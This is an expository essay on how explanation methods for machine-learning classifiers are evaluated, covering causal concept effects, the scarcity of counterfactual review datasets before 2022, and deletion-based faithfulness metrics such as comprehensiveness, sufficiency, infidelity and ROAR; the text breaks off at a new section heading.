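# Comparing explanation methods for AI models: the missing interventional data and the attempts to supply it

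## What an explanation claims and how it could be checked

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input, and produces a claim about what the model's output depended on. People need such methods mostly for neural networks, which compute their outputs through too many layered steps for anyone to see the reasons directly. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and someone denied a loan by a model may want to know why. Researchers have proposed many methods, but it is hard to tell which ones give correct answers, because checking an explanation requires a kind of data that rarely occurs naturally.

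As a running example, suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reads a restaurant review and predicts a rating of four stars on a scale of one to five. The review, a toy example from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." What did the prediction depend on?

### Three answers to the same question

One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input an importance score. For text, the parts are usually words, so the scores might be +1.1 for "excellent", −0.9 for "rude" and close to zero for "and" (the numbers are invented). LIME, a well-known method introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), computes such scores by deleting words from the text at random and running the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum of words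 to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more, and uses the weights of the words as their scores. The paper tests LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

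A rationale is a few words of the input, offered as the basis of the output. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) require a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. They train two networks together, one to pick words and the other to predict the rating from those words alone, and they penalise selections that are long or scattered. For a beer review with five stars for look, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" would be a good rationale. For the lobster review, it might be "excellent lobster" and "rude waiter".

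The remaining kind of answer, a concept-based explanation, uses properties that people reason with, such as food quality or service, instead of individual words. For example, good food might have raised the predicted rating by two stars and bad service lowered it by one. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERTy* that a text can convey a concept implicitly. A diner who writes "we sent the lobster back twice" makes it clear that the food was bad without using any critical words, and a list of word scores has no obvious place to record that. Concept-based explanations can describe the model's behaviour on one review (local) or across all reviews (global).

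(Language models can also produce explanations in prose, or write out reasoning steps before they answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats both alongside word highlights. Whether the prose matches what the model computed is the same question again.)

These answers need different checks. If the word scores are right, deleting "rude" should raise the prediction. If the rationale is right, the classifier should still predict about four stars from the selected words alone. If the concept-based explanation is right, the prediction should drop by about two stars for a review of the same evening but with bad lobster. This last check requires a review that nobody wrote.

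### Convincing explanations and correct ones

Most people would accept an explanation that mentions lobster and waiters, but their acceptance tells us little about the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. If the classifier had relied on the length of the review, "excellent lobster" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

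Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having people judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Reference answers written by people don't work either, because they record what a model should have looked at, while an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes. Even explanations that help people do their jobs may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, because they would trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would still misstate what the model relied on.

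They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers still use this vocabulary, but they have had less success measuring faithfulness. Sun still describes it as an open validation problem in 2026, because researchers have to use stand-in measures whose conclusions vary across tasks and models.

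An explanation can also describe the world accurately but the model inaccurately. Food quality affects both the rating a diner gives and the rating a classifier predicts, but the two effects can differ in size. Abraham and colleagues measured both on pairs of reviews that differed in a single aspect. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised the predictions of a classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. An explanation that put the effect of service at 0.98 would describe the human raters accurately and the classifier badly. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, noting that causal analysis normally studies outcomes in the world, but when the task is to explain a model, the outcome is the model's prediction.

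### Observing and intervening

Comparing a classifier's average output on reviews that praise the food with its average on reviews that pan it does not isolate the effect of food, because restaurants with good food tend to have good service too. This is called confounding, where two concepts vary together and the effect of one is mistaken for the effect of the other. Confounding is common in real reviews. In the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, the ratings for different aspects of a beer (look, smell, taste and so on) had an average correlation of 63.5%, and the most closely correlated pair reached 79.1%.

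Confounding can produce serious false alarms. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that judges whether news articles are positive or negative. Commentators choose harsher adjectives for politicians they dislike, so some politicians' names appear more often with harsh adjectives. A method that measures only correlations may report that the name drives the prediction, making the classifier look politically biased even if it responds only to the adjectives.

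*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case with photographs. Cars and bicycles often appear together in the training images (correlation 0.8), but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Many methods would still offer "car" as an explanation for the label "bicycle", even though editing the cars out of the pictures hardly changes the classifier's output.

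Editing out the cars is an intervention. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving its other causes untouched, whereas an observation only picks out the cases where the variable happens to have that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard formal treatment. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and a noise term. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl writes this operation as *do*. The difference between intervening and observing matters because even complete statistics on diseases and their symptoms do not show whether removing the symptoms would cure the disease.

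The counterpart for a single review is a counterfactual text, which is what the diner would have written if one concept had been different and the rest of the situation the same. If the food had been terrible, the toy review would read "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter."

Every number inside a neural network is open to inspection, and anyone can run the network again. Yet *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) notes that explaining one runs into the basic problem of all causal inference, because nobody ever observes the counterfactual version of a given real input. It would be easy to get the model's response to a counterfactual review, but the review itself is missing.

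### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues turned this into a quantity. Write $f(X)$ for the model's output on a text $X$, and let a concept $C$ change from value $c$ to value $c'$. The causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the texts that could arise. In words, it is the average output if every review had good food, minus the average output if every review had bad food. The individual version does the same for one review and keeps that reviewer's circumstances fixed. In practice it comes down to one subtraction, the model's output on the counterfactual text minus its output on the original.

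The formula assumes that one concept can be changed while the others stay as they are, which Goyal and colleagues admit may fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. The average also depends on the process that produces the texts, so the concept of food may affect a classifier differently in short online reviews than in newspaper columns.

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how far apart observing and intervening can be. Let it score each review as

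$$f = 1 + 2 \times \text{food} + 1 \times \text{service}$$

with each concept equal to 1 when good and 0 when bad. Service is good in 80% of the reviews with good food and in 20% of those with bad food. Out of 200 reviews, half of them with good food, that gives:

| Food | Service | Model's score | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 4 | 80 |
| good | bad | 3 | 20 |
| bad | good | 2 | 20 |
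| bad | bad | 1 | 80 |

The good-food reviews average 3.8 stars and the bad-food reviews 1.2, so comparing observed reviews gives a food effect of 2.6 stars. But switching the food in any review in the table, while keeping the service the same, changes the score by exactly 2.0. The extra 0.6 comes from service, which adds 1 star when it is good and is good in 80% of the good-food reviews but only 20% of the bad-food ones (1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6).

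The same comparison is less accurate for service, giving an effect of 2.2 when the true effect is 1.0. It would report an effect of 1.2 even if the model gave service no weight. Collecting a million reviews would not correct this error, because more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

The 0.6 counts as an error because the example assumes that good food and good service share a source, perhaps a competent owner. If good food instead improved the service, because contented diners are easier to wait on, changing the food would also change the service, and the full effect of food, including the change in service, would be 2.6. The 200 reviews would be the same in both cases. This illustrates Pearl's point that no statistical method can detect confounding from data alone, and that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption which those data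 cannot test. "The effect of food" therefore also needs a convention for whether other concepts may change with it. Goyal and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed, while Toker and colleagues let the change spread to whichever concepts depend on the one they changed.

This dispute also arises in feature attribution. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, which can be applied in two ways. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a baseline value, and the other measures how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and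 waist size. The second version gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that observing suits someone who wants to learn about the world through a model, while intervening suits someone who wants to explain the model itself. In a test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, the observing version recovered more of the true genes. In a test with loan applicants, the intervening version was far better at identifying changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk of default. The standing objection to intervening is that it can feed a model combinations of features that never occur in reality. The same objection applies to text, since a counterfactual review is of little use if no diner could have written it.

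### The ideal test and its absence

With these pieces in place, it is fairly easy to describe how a check should go. Abraham and colleagues set it out in three steps:

1. Change a specific concept in the model's input without changing anything that varies along with it.
2. Observe what this does to the model's prediction.
3. Score each explanation method by how accurately it predicted that change.

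In the worked example, a review with good food and bad service scores 3. The same review rewritten with bad food scores 1, a drop of 2.0. A method that compares groups of observed reviews would have predicted a drop of 2.6, an error of 0.6. Another method that predicted a drop of 1.9 would be off by only 0.1 and would rank higher. The comparison uses the same reviews for both methods and does not depend on whether either explanation looks sensible.

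The test favours methods that put a number on the change. Concept-based explanations can do this, but a rationale can't without some further rule, because a handful of selected words doesn't imply how much bad lobster would have lowered the model's prediction. Abraham and colleagues therefore compared only concept-based methods. Recent work on other kinds of explanation keeps returning to the same principle. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also asks for counterfactual predictions that someone then checks against the model's behaviour under intervention.

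The test requires an interventional dataset, which pairs inputs with versions in which an intervention has changed a single concept. Feder and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers would need such datasets to compare causal explanation methods, and they built a few small ones. Two years later, Abraham and colleagues introduced CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, in a paper that found the field still lacked such datasets and had no agreed benchmark of another kind. As a result, they wrote, "explanation methods are often evaluated individually, and without comparison to alternatives".

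## Why interventional datasets were missing before 2022

Interventional datasets were missing before 2022 because counterfactual reviews were scarce. Predictions were easy to collect, since anyone with a copy of a classifier could run a million reviews through it and record the results, without the patients or months of waiting that a drug trial needs.

### The dinner that did not happen

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its usual name, building on earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit $u$, which might be a patient, a pupil or a room. The effect of a treatment on that unit is

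$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome with the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome without it. The fundamental problem of causal inference is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one, so nobody will ever see how much the new programme changed that child's test score.

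Holland contrasts the pupil with a light switch. Most people would flick the switch, watch the light come on and conclude that they know both outcomes. They are assuming that the room responds the same way each time and that the earlier state does not affect the later one. A trained classifier with fixed weights satisfies both assumptions about as well as anything can, but a diner satisfies neither, because someone who has eaten a good lobster cannot then eat a bad one as if for the first time.

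Explaining a text classifier involves both situations in sequence. An evening in a restaurant leads to a review, and the review leads to a prediction. The first step is like the child's school year, and the second is like the light switch. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* distinguishes two unobserved sources of a review: the experience and the circumstances in which the review was written. A true counterfactual would keep both the same and change only the food.

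*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey, attributes the lack of real-world benchmarks for estimating causal effects from text to the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we can't observe what would have happened to the same case under a different condition. That is fair for effects in the world, such as whether a forum post would have received more likes with a different profile icon. It only partly applies to explanations of a model, because we can run the model on any text and observe its response.

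Holland also describes a statistical solution, which is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. If researchers assign the treatment at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, and the difference between their averages estimates the average effect. A researcher could in principle serve bad lobster to a random half of a restaurant's customers and collect the reviews. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another survey, explains that such experiments are rare because they are often expensive, slow or unethical. The lobster experiment would also leave individual predictions unexplained because, as Holland points out, an average reveals little about a particular unit when the effect varies a lot between units.

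### Why real reviews make poor pairs

Without an experiment, researchers have only the reviews that people happened to write. Comparing these directly mixes the effect of food with the effect of service, which is why the worked example gave 2.6 stars instead of 2.0.

Matching is a reasonable way to estimate an effect, but it gives an unreliable reference answer for scoring other estimates. It pairs a review with another real one that describes bad food but the same service, decor and noise level. Such reviews are not hard to find once the concepts have labels. *Causal Proxy Models* drew 74,574 matched pairs from a set of restaurant reviews that yielded 19,684 pairs of human edits. But a matched review comes from a different diner, perhaps at a different restaurant, and it may differ in price, length, spelling and tone, none of which has a label. The classifier could be responding to any of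 these differences.

Deleting the concept from the text doesn't isolate it either. In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues consider removing a politician's name from a news article. A classifier could probably still work out who the article was about, because related words in the text also convey the concept. Replacing the politician with another is even harder, since the choice of politician also affects which topics come up.

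### What "all else equal" means in a text

If the pairs do not occur naturally, someone has to write them. The instruction to make the food bad and leave everything else unchanged sounds simple. Here are an invented review and two edits that follow that instruction.

- Original: "The lobster was superb, so we stayed for dessert and have booked again."
- Edit that keeps the rest of the evening: "The lobster was awful, but we stayed for dessert and have booked again."
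- Edit that lets the evening change: "The lobster was awful, so we skipped dessert and won't be back."

Keeping dessert and the booking changes very few words but makes the diner's behaviour slightly odd. Removing both makes the account more believable but changes three things instead of one. Suppose a classifier predicts five stars for the original review, three when the diner books again, and one when the diner leaves for good. The measured effect of bad food is then a drop of either two stars or four. A method that predicted a drop of two is either exactly right or wrong by two stars, depending on which edit is used, though neither editor made a mistake.

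In causal inference, dessert and the booking are called mediators because the food influences them and they in turn affect the text. Toker and colleagues let mediators change and hold fixed only the confounders, such as a competent owner responsible for both good food and good service. Distinguishing mediators from confounders requires knowing which concepts influence which, and reviews alone do not provide that information.

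The survey by Feder and colleagues gives the example of converting a text from US to UK English. "Colors" becomes "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if the country is supposed to have influenced what the text is about, and not just how the writer spelled it. The survey also mentions turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" constant, where it is hard to say what would count as success. If annotators settle such questions by intuition, it is difficult to know what one can conclude from the pairs of original and edited texts.

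*Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) studies the same question in fiction, where a story has to be rewritten after one of its conditions changes. The rewrite should keep the events that do not depend on the condition and change its consequences, which creates a trade-off between a natural story and a minimal edit. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about images, finding that changing one feature while preserving all the others is correct for some causal relationships and wrong for others.

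The starting point also needs a convention because, as Holland stresses, an effect is always relative to some alternative. In the toy example from Abraham and colleagues, a review describing excellent lobster has four stars. It would have two if the lobster were terrible and three if the review didn't mention food. The effect of good food is therefore two stars relative to bad food and one star relative to no mention of food.

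Dataset builders can deal with these ambiguities by choosing a convention and stating it in the instructions, but not by spending more money.

### Labels and unreliable generators

Even after a pair of reviews is written, someone has to confirm that the two differ in what they say about the food but not the service. Some sites collect separate scores for food and service, but most texts have no such labels. Abraham and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge each text on each of four concepts, making twenty judgements per text in addition to any rating of the whole review. Restaurant reviews are also an easy case, because the list of concepts is short and fairly obvious. For news articles, *CausaLM* notes that it isn't clear which concepts should be treated as having generated the text.

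Software that rewrote texts reliably would have removed much of the labour. The simplest method is to swap keywords, which the survey by Feder and colleagues considers suitable for small closed sets of words such as pronouns. For other concepts, swapping keywords may produce awkward text or miss some of the ways a text expresses the concept. Generative models could in principle do more, but in 2020 *CausaLM* judged realistic counterfactual text still too hard for them in most cases. Explaining a single prediction is especially demanding, because the generator must change one concept in a particular text and preserve everything else. It is much easier to generate two separate plausible reviews, one that praises the food and one that criticises it. In 2022 Abraham and colleagues still described the automatic generation of counterfactual text as a work in progress.

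A more serious problem than clumsy prose was that a generator trained on correlated data can reproduce the correlation in its output. *Counterfactual Image Editing* demonstrates this with pictures of coloured digits, some of which also contain a bar. In the training pictures, the bar is correlated with certain colours and digits but doesn't cause them, so removing it should change neither. Two earlier kinds of generator removed the bar but were also liable to turn the digit red and replace it with a larger one. Pairs made this way would contain the confounding they were meant to eliminate.

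The problem continued after 2022 in milder forms. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) changed the city where a language model located the Louvre, then generated new versions of 75 sentences that had originally placed the museum in Paris. The new versions were similar in meaning to the originals, but details other than the city had also changed.

### Edited reviews that changed the verdict

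People were rewriting texts by hand well before 2022. The best-known collection comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They hired crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse, with instructions to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. This produced 2,440 reviews, each with a revised version. They did the same for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised one sentence at a time so that a different answer became correct, producing 9,064 revised pairs.

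The revised reviews were meant to help train more robust classifiers. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80% on other originals but only 51% on revised ones, no better than guessing. It had learned to treat words like "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. The editors left such words alone, so in the combined data these words appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews and no longer helped predict the verdict. The same kind of classifier trained on both originals and revisions scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions.

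The film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected look very close to what explanation research needed, but they had only one intervention, flipping the review's verdict. Editors could do that however they liked, and the paper lists eight common techniques, including inserting a sarcastic aside, swapping an adjective and changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10".

Suppose a review praises both the acting and the script. One editor might make it negative by criticizing the acting, another by criticizing the script, and a third by putting scare quotes around "thriller". The difference between a classifier's outputs on the original and edited versions can't be attributed to acting or script specifically, so it can't be used to check an explanation method's estimate that acting has an effect of 0.3. The pairs couldn't be sorted by concept afterwards either, because the reviews had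 no concept labels. Overall sentiment could be treated as the concept, but the test would be very weak, since almost any method would show that a sentiment classifier responds to sentiment.

The paper reports two other measurements that matter for scoring explanations. Two editors revised each film review, and the places where they changed the text overlapped by only 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. So people given the same instructions produced quite different counterfactuals, even when the target was as simple as "make it negative". BERT could also tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Editing evidently leaves traces, and if a classifier responds to them, the comparison will wrongly attribute its response to the concept.

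Researchers who did isolate single concepts before 2022 mostly relied on templates and rule-based changes, which gave much simpler texts than people write.

### Principle, cost and habit

The only obstacle that nobody can ever remove is that we cannot observe the review a diner would have written after a different dinner. But this does little to explain why the datasets were missing before 2022, because it was still true in 2022. The pairs that Abraham and colleagues published are approximations by crowdworkers who imagined a different evening. The meaning of "all else equal" also remained ambiguous. Toker and colleagues argue that scoring a method against human edits measures how well it mimics human editing. This is a serious objection to such a dataset, but it did not prevent anyone from building one.

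Cost is a better candidate, but a modest interventional dataset seems to have been affordable in 2019. *CausaLM* calls manual rewriting implausible for large datasets, though a test set can be fairly small. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and spent $10,778 in all. At those prices, rewriting 500 reviews once for each of four concepts would cost $1,300, and collecting twenty concept judgements on each of the 2,500 original and rewritten texts would add $7,500. This estimate is rough, since prices for one task may not carry over to another. Such a dataset would not have needed better text generators either, since the 2022 dataset used human editors.

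The remaining explanation is habit, or priorities. The people paying for counterfactual texts wanted robust classifiers, but different instructions would have made the texts useful for explanation research instead. *Causal Machine Learning* suggests, optimistically, that the wider shortage arose because the field was young. Reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, had similar problems about a decade earlier, until good simulators arrived. The survey's pessimistic view is that enough real interventional data may not come soon. It notes that some well-funded laboratories closed their robotics projects because they lacked training data.

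The field's youth has become a weaker explanation for the shortage since then. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) found that causal machine learning in general still relied on a handful of hand-crafted or partly synthetic datasets, so explanation research was not the only area short of data. Explanation researchers may have felt less pressure than those in other fields to pay for rewritten texts, because deleting words from existing texts cost almost nothing.

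## Tests that delete parts of the input, and why none became the standard

A classifier accepts any string of text, even one with words missing. Researchers without counterfactual reviews could therefore remove the words that an explanation marked as important, run the classifier again and check whether its output changed. Many numerical tests of feature attributions and rationales work this way. They differ in which words they remove and in what counts as a good result, and either choice can change which explanation scores best.

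### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of the best-known scores in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for language models that give rationales for their predictions. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts for a text $x$, and let $R$ be the rationale. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the text without the rationale's words and $x^{R}$ for those words alone. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the definitions as

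$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when you delete the rationale, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when you delete everything except the rationale, so a low value is good, despite the name. Both use the probability of the class predicted for the original input. If the classifier predicted four stars for the original review, $s$ is still the probability of four stars, even if the classifier would give the altered text two.

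Take the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with the rationale "excellent lobster" and "rude waiter", and suppose the classifier gives four stars a probability of 0.80. Without the rationale, the text reads "and decor, but", and the probability falls to 0.30. With the rationale alone, it is 0.75. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency 0.05, both of which look good. (The probabilities are invented.)

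Applying either formula to a feature attribution requires a cut-off. The usual rule selects the $k$ highest-scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the scores themselves. Let $\phi$ be the list of scores and $I$ a random change to the input, so that $x - I$ is the altered input:

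$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

For text, one can code each word as 1 if present and 0 if absent. $I$ then has a 1 for every deleted word, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores. If "excellent" has a score of 0.3 and "lobster" 0.1, the explanation implies that deleting both lowers the probability by 0.4. If the actual drop is 0.3, the squared error is 0.01. Infidelity is the average squared error over many random deletions, and lower is better.

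Infidelity comes close to the ideal test that Abraham and colleagues described because it compares a predicted change in the classifier's output with the actual change. It requires only repeated runs of the classifier, not annotators or rewritten reviews. The remaining difference is that it changes the input by deleting parts of it.

### What a deletion changes

Deleting a word from a review is an intervention. The original and edited reviews differ only in that word, so it doesn't matter that "excellent" and "friendly" tend to occur in the same reviews. If we instead compared different reviews with and without "excellent", we could mistake the effect of "friendly" for the effect of "excellent".

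But these tests intervene on words, not concepts. Deleting "rude" from the lobster review leaves it ending in "but waiter", which doesn't describe good service but still refers to service. In "The food was not bad", deleting "not" turns faint praise into a complaint, and deleting "bad" leaves an unfinished sentence. In the review by the diner who sent the lobster back twice, deleting any single word could have almost no effect on the prediction, even if the classifier responds strongly to bad food. None of these deletions shows how the prediction would differ if the food had been bad instead of good.

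The other problem is that deletion produces texts unlike any the classifier learned from, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. When a restaurant review is reduced to "and decor, but" and the probability of four stars drops to 0.30, the missing mention of lobster might be responsible, or the classifier might be responding erratically to broken text. Comprehensiveness attributes the whole drop to the rationale in both cases.

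The problem is easier to see in images and tables, because a pixel or a column must contain some value. The tester might replace a deleted value with zero, the average, a blurred copy or a value from another example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the meaning of an "absent" feature as a modelling choice, often the most consequential one in methods based on Shapley values. Any test that removes features requires the same choice, so two laboratories can report the same metric after running different tests.

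### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the accuracy lost after deleting pixels comes from the inputs being unfamiliar to the model. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test picture with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the necessary information, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

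Their remedy, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), goes like this:

1. Train a classifier and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every picture, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels, say 30%, with the average value for each colour channel.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

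Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the effect of retraining on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry any information about the answer. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy declined early, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

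The main experiment used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). On each dataset, it compared 18 variants of explanation methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs per combination, for a total of 1,350 trained networks. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and a filter that marks edges in the picture as controls. Neither uses the classifier, so any method that explains the classifier should beat both.

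The three basic methods didn't beat the random ranking: plain gradients (how sensitive the output is to each pixel), guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and integrated gradients (gradients added up along a path from a black image to the real one). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy estimates for each image, did far better than random. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages 15 estimates without squaring them, did worse than a single estimate.

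Some popular methods scored poorly on ROAR, but they may still have been right about the classifier, because ROAR scores an explanation of one network by the accuracy of another. For example, a classifier might recognise ducks only by their beaks, and an explanation might correctly highlight the beaks. When the beaks are removed and a new classifier is trained, it learns to use feathers and webbed feet instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

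Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original one, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. When accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant. If they were redundant, accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed, so they test several levels of removal. This can detect redundancy, but it doesn't help identify which of several redundant clues the original classifier used, which the duck explanation correctly identified.

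Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that this worry is justified, using images of two pixels. The first pixel always equals the correct label and the second is noise. The model depends sometimes on the first pixel and sometimes on the second, and an accurate explanation selects whichever one matters. When it selects the second, ROAR removes only noise, so the new classifier can still predict the label from the first pixel and the explanation scores badly. A fixed explanation that always selects the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, even though it contains no information about the model.

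Song and colleagues looked for the same failure in real images by blurring finished attribution maps, using either a standard Gaussian filter or one that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours. The filters use neither the picture nor the classifier, so by the data processing inequality they can't add information about the classifier. If ROAR measured such information, blurring should not improve the score.

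The Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, and the other filter improved it in 74. With ROAD, a later variant that changes how the pixels are removed, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and one method, Grad-CAM, showed no clear pattern.

The shape of the deleted area seems to explain the bias. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 61.95% when a random 90% of individual pixels were removed, but 5.33% when a single random rectangle covering 90% of the picture was removed. The rectangle hides the bird, which stays recognisable when the gaps are scattered. Blurry maps delete pixels in clumps, so they benefit from the same effect. This could have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the 2018 results, but blurriness can't fully explain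 those results, because plain SmoothGrad also averages noisy maps and did badly.

So retraining removes one confusion but introduces another. It also takes a lot of compute, because each method needs its own set of newly trained networks, and few people have the resources to do that for a large language model.

### The same model, opposite rankings

Even with no unfamiliar inputs and no retraining, deletion tests can contradict each other. Consider a classifier that reads a three-word review, "Delicious, tasty, friendly", and predicts that it is positive. Call the words A, B and C. The invented probabilities are:

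| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 |
| B and C (A deleted) | 0.93 |
| A and B (C deleted) | 0.88 |
| A alone | 0.85 |
| C alone | 0.65 |

One explanation offers "delicious" as the rationale and another offers "friendly". Deleting "delicious" lowers the model's score from 0.95 to 0.93 (a drop of 0.02), and deleting "friendly" lowers it to 0.88 (0.07), so "friendly" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Keeping only "delicious" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.85 (0.10), and keeping only "friendly" lowers it to 0.65 (0.30), so "delicious" is better by sufficiency.

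This classifier is ordinary. "Delicious" is strong evidence of a positive review, but "tasty" provides much the same evidence, so deleting either word has little effect. "Friendly" is weaker evidence but has no substitute. Both sets of numbers are exact, so collecting more data would not bring them closer together.

Infidelity does not break the tie, because its verdict depends on which deletions the tester chooses. If the tester deletes only A or only C, an explanation with zero error must give "delicious" a score of 0.02 and "friendly" 0.07. If the tester instead deletes two words at a time, leaving A or C alone, a perfect explanation must satisfy

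$$\phi_B + \phi_C = 0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \phi_A + \phi_B = 0.30$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\phi_A - \phi_C = 0.20$. "Delicious" now has to score 0.20 higher than "friendly", whereas before it had to score 0.05 lower. Both versions of the test use infidelity on the same classifier and review.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three metrics can disagree at once. Their model has four input features and an output of 20, and no feature ever lowers the output. Deleting the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of importance scores and, for the two rationale metrics, keep the two highest-scoring features of each:

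| Importance scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric, so someone promoting a particular method could report only the metric that favors it, without misstating any numbers.

The first row also shows that the test is circular when it deletes features one at a time. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score is then the list of drops that the test measures, so a method that works by deleting features one at a time will score best by construction. Scoring best is therefore weak evidence that the method's explanations are useful for anything else.

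### How far the metrics agree in practice

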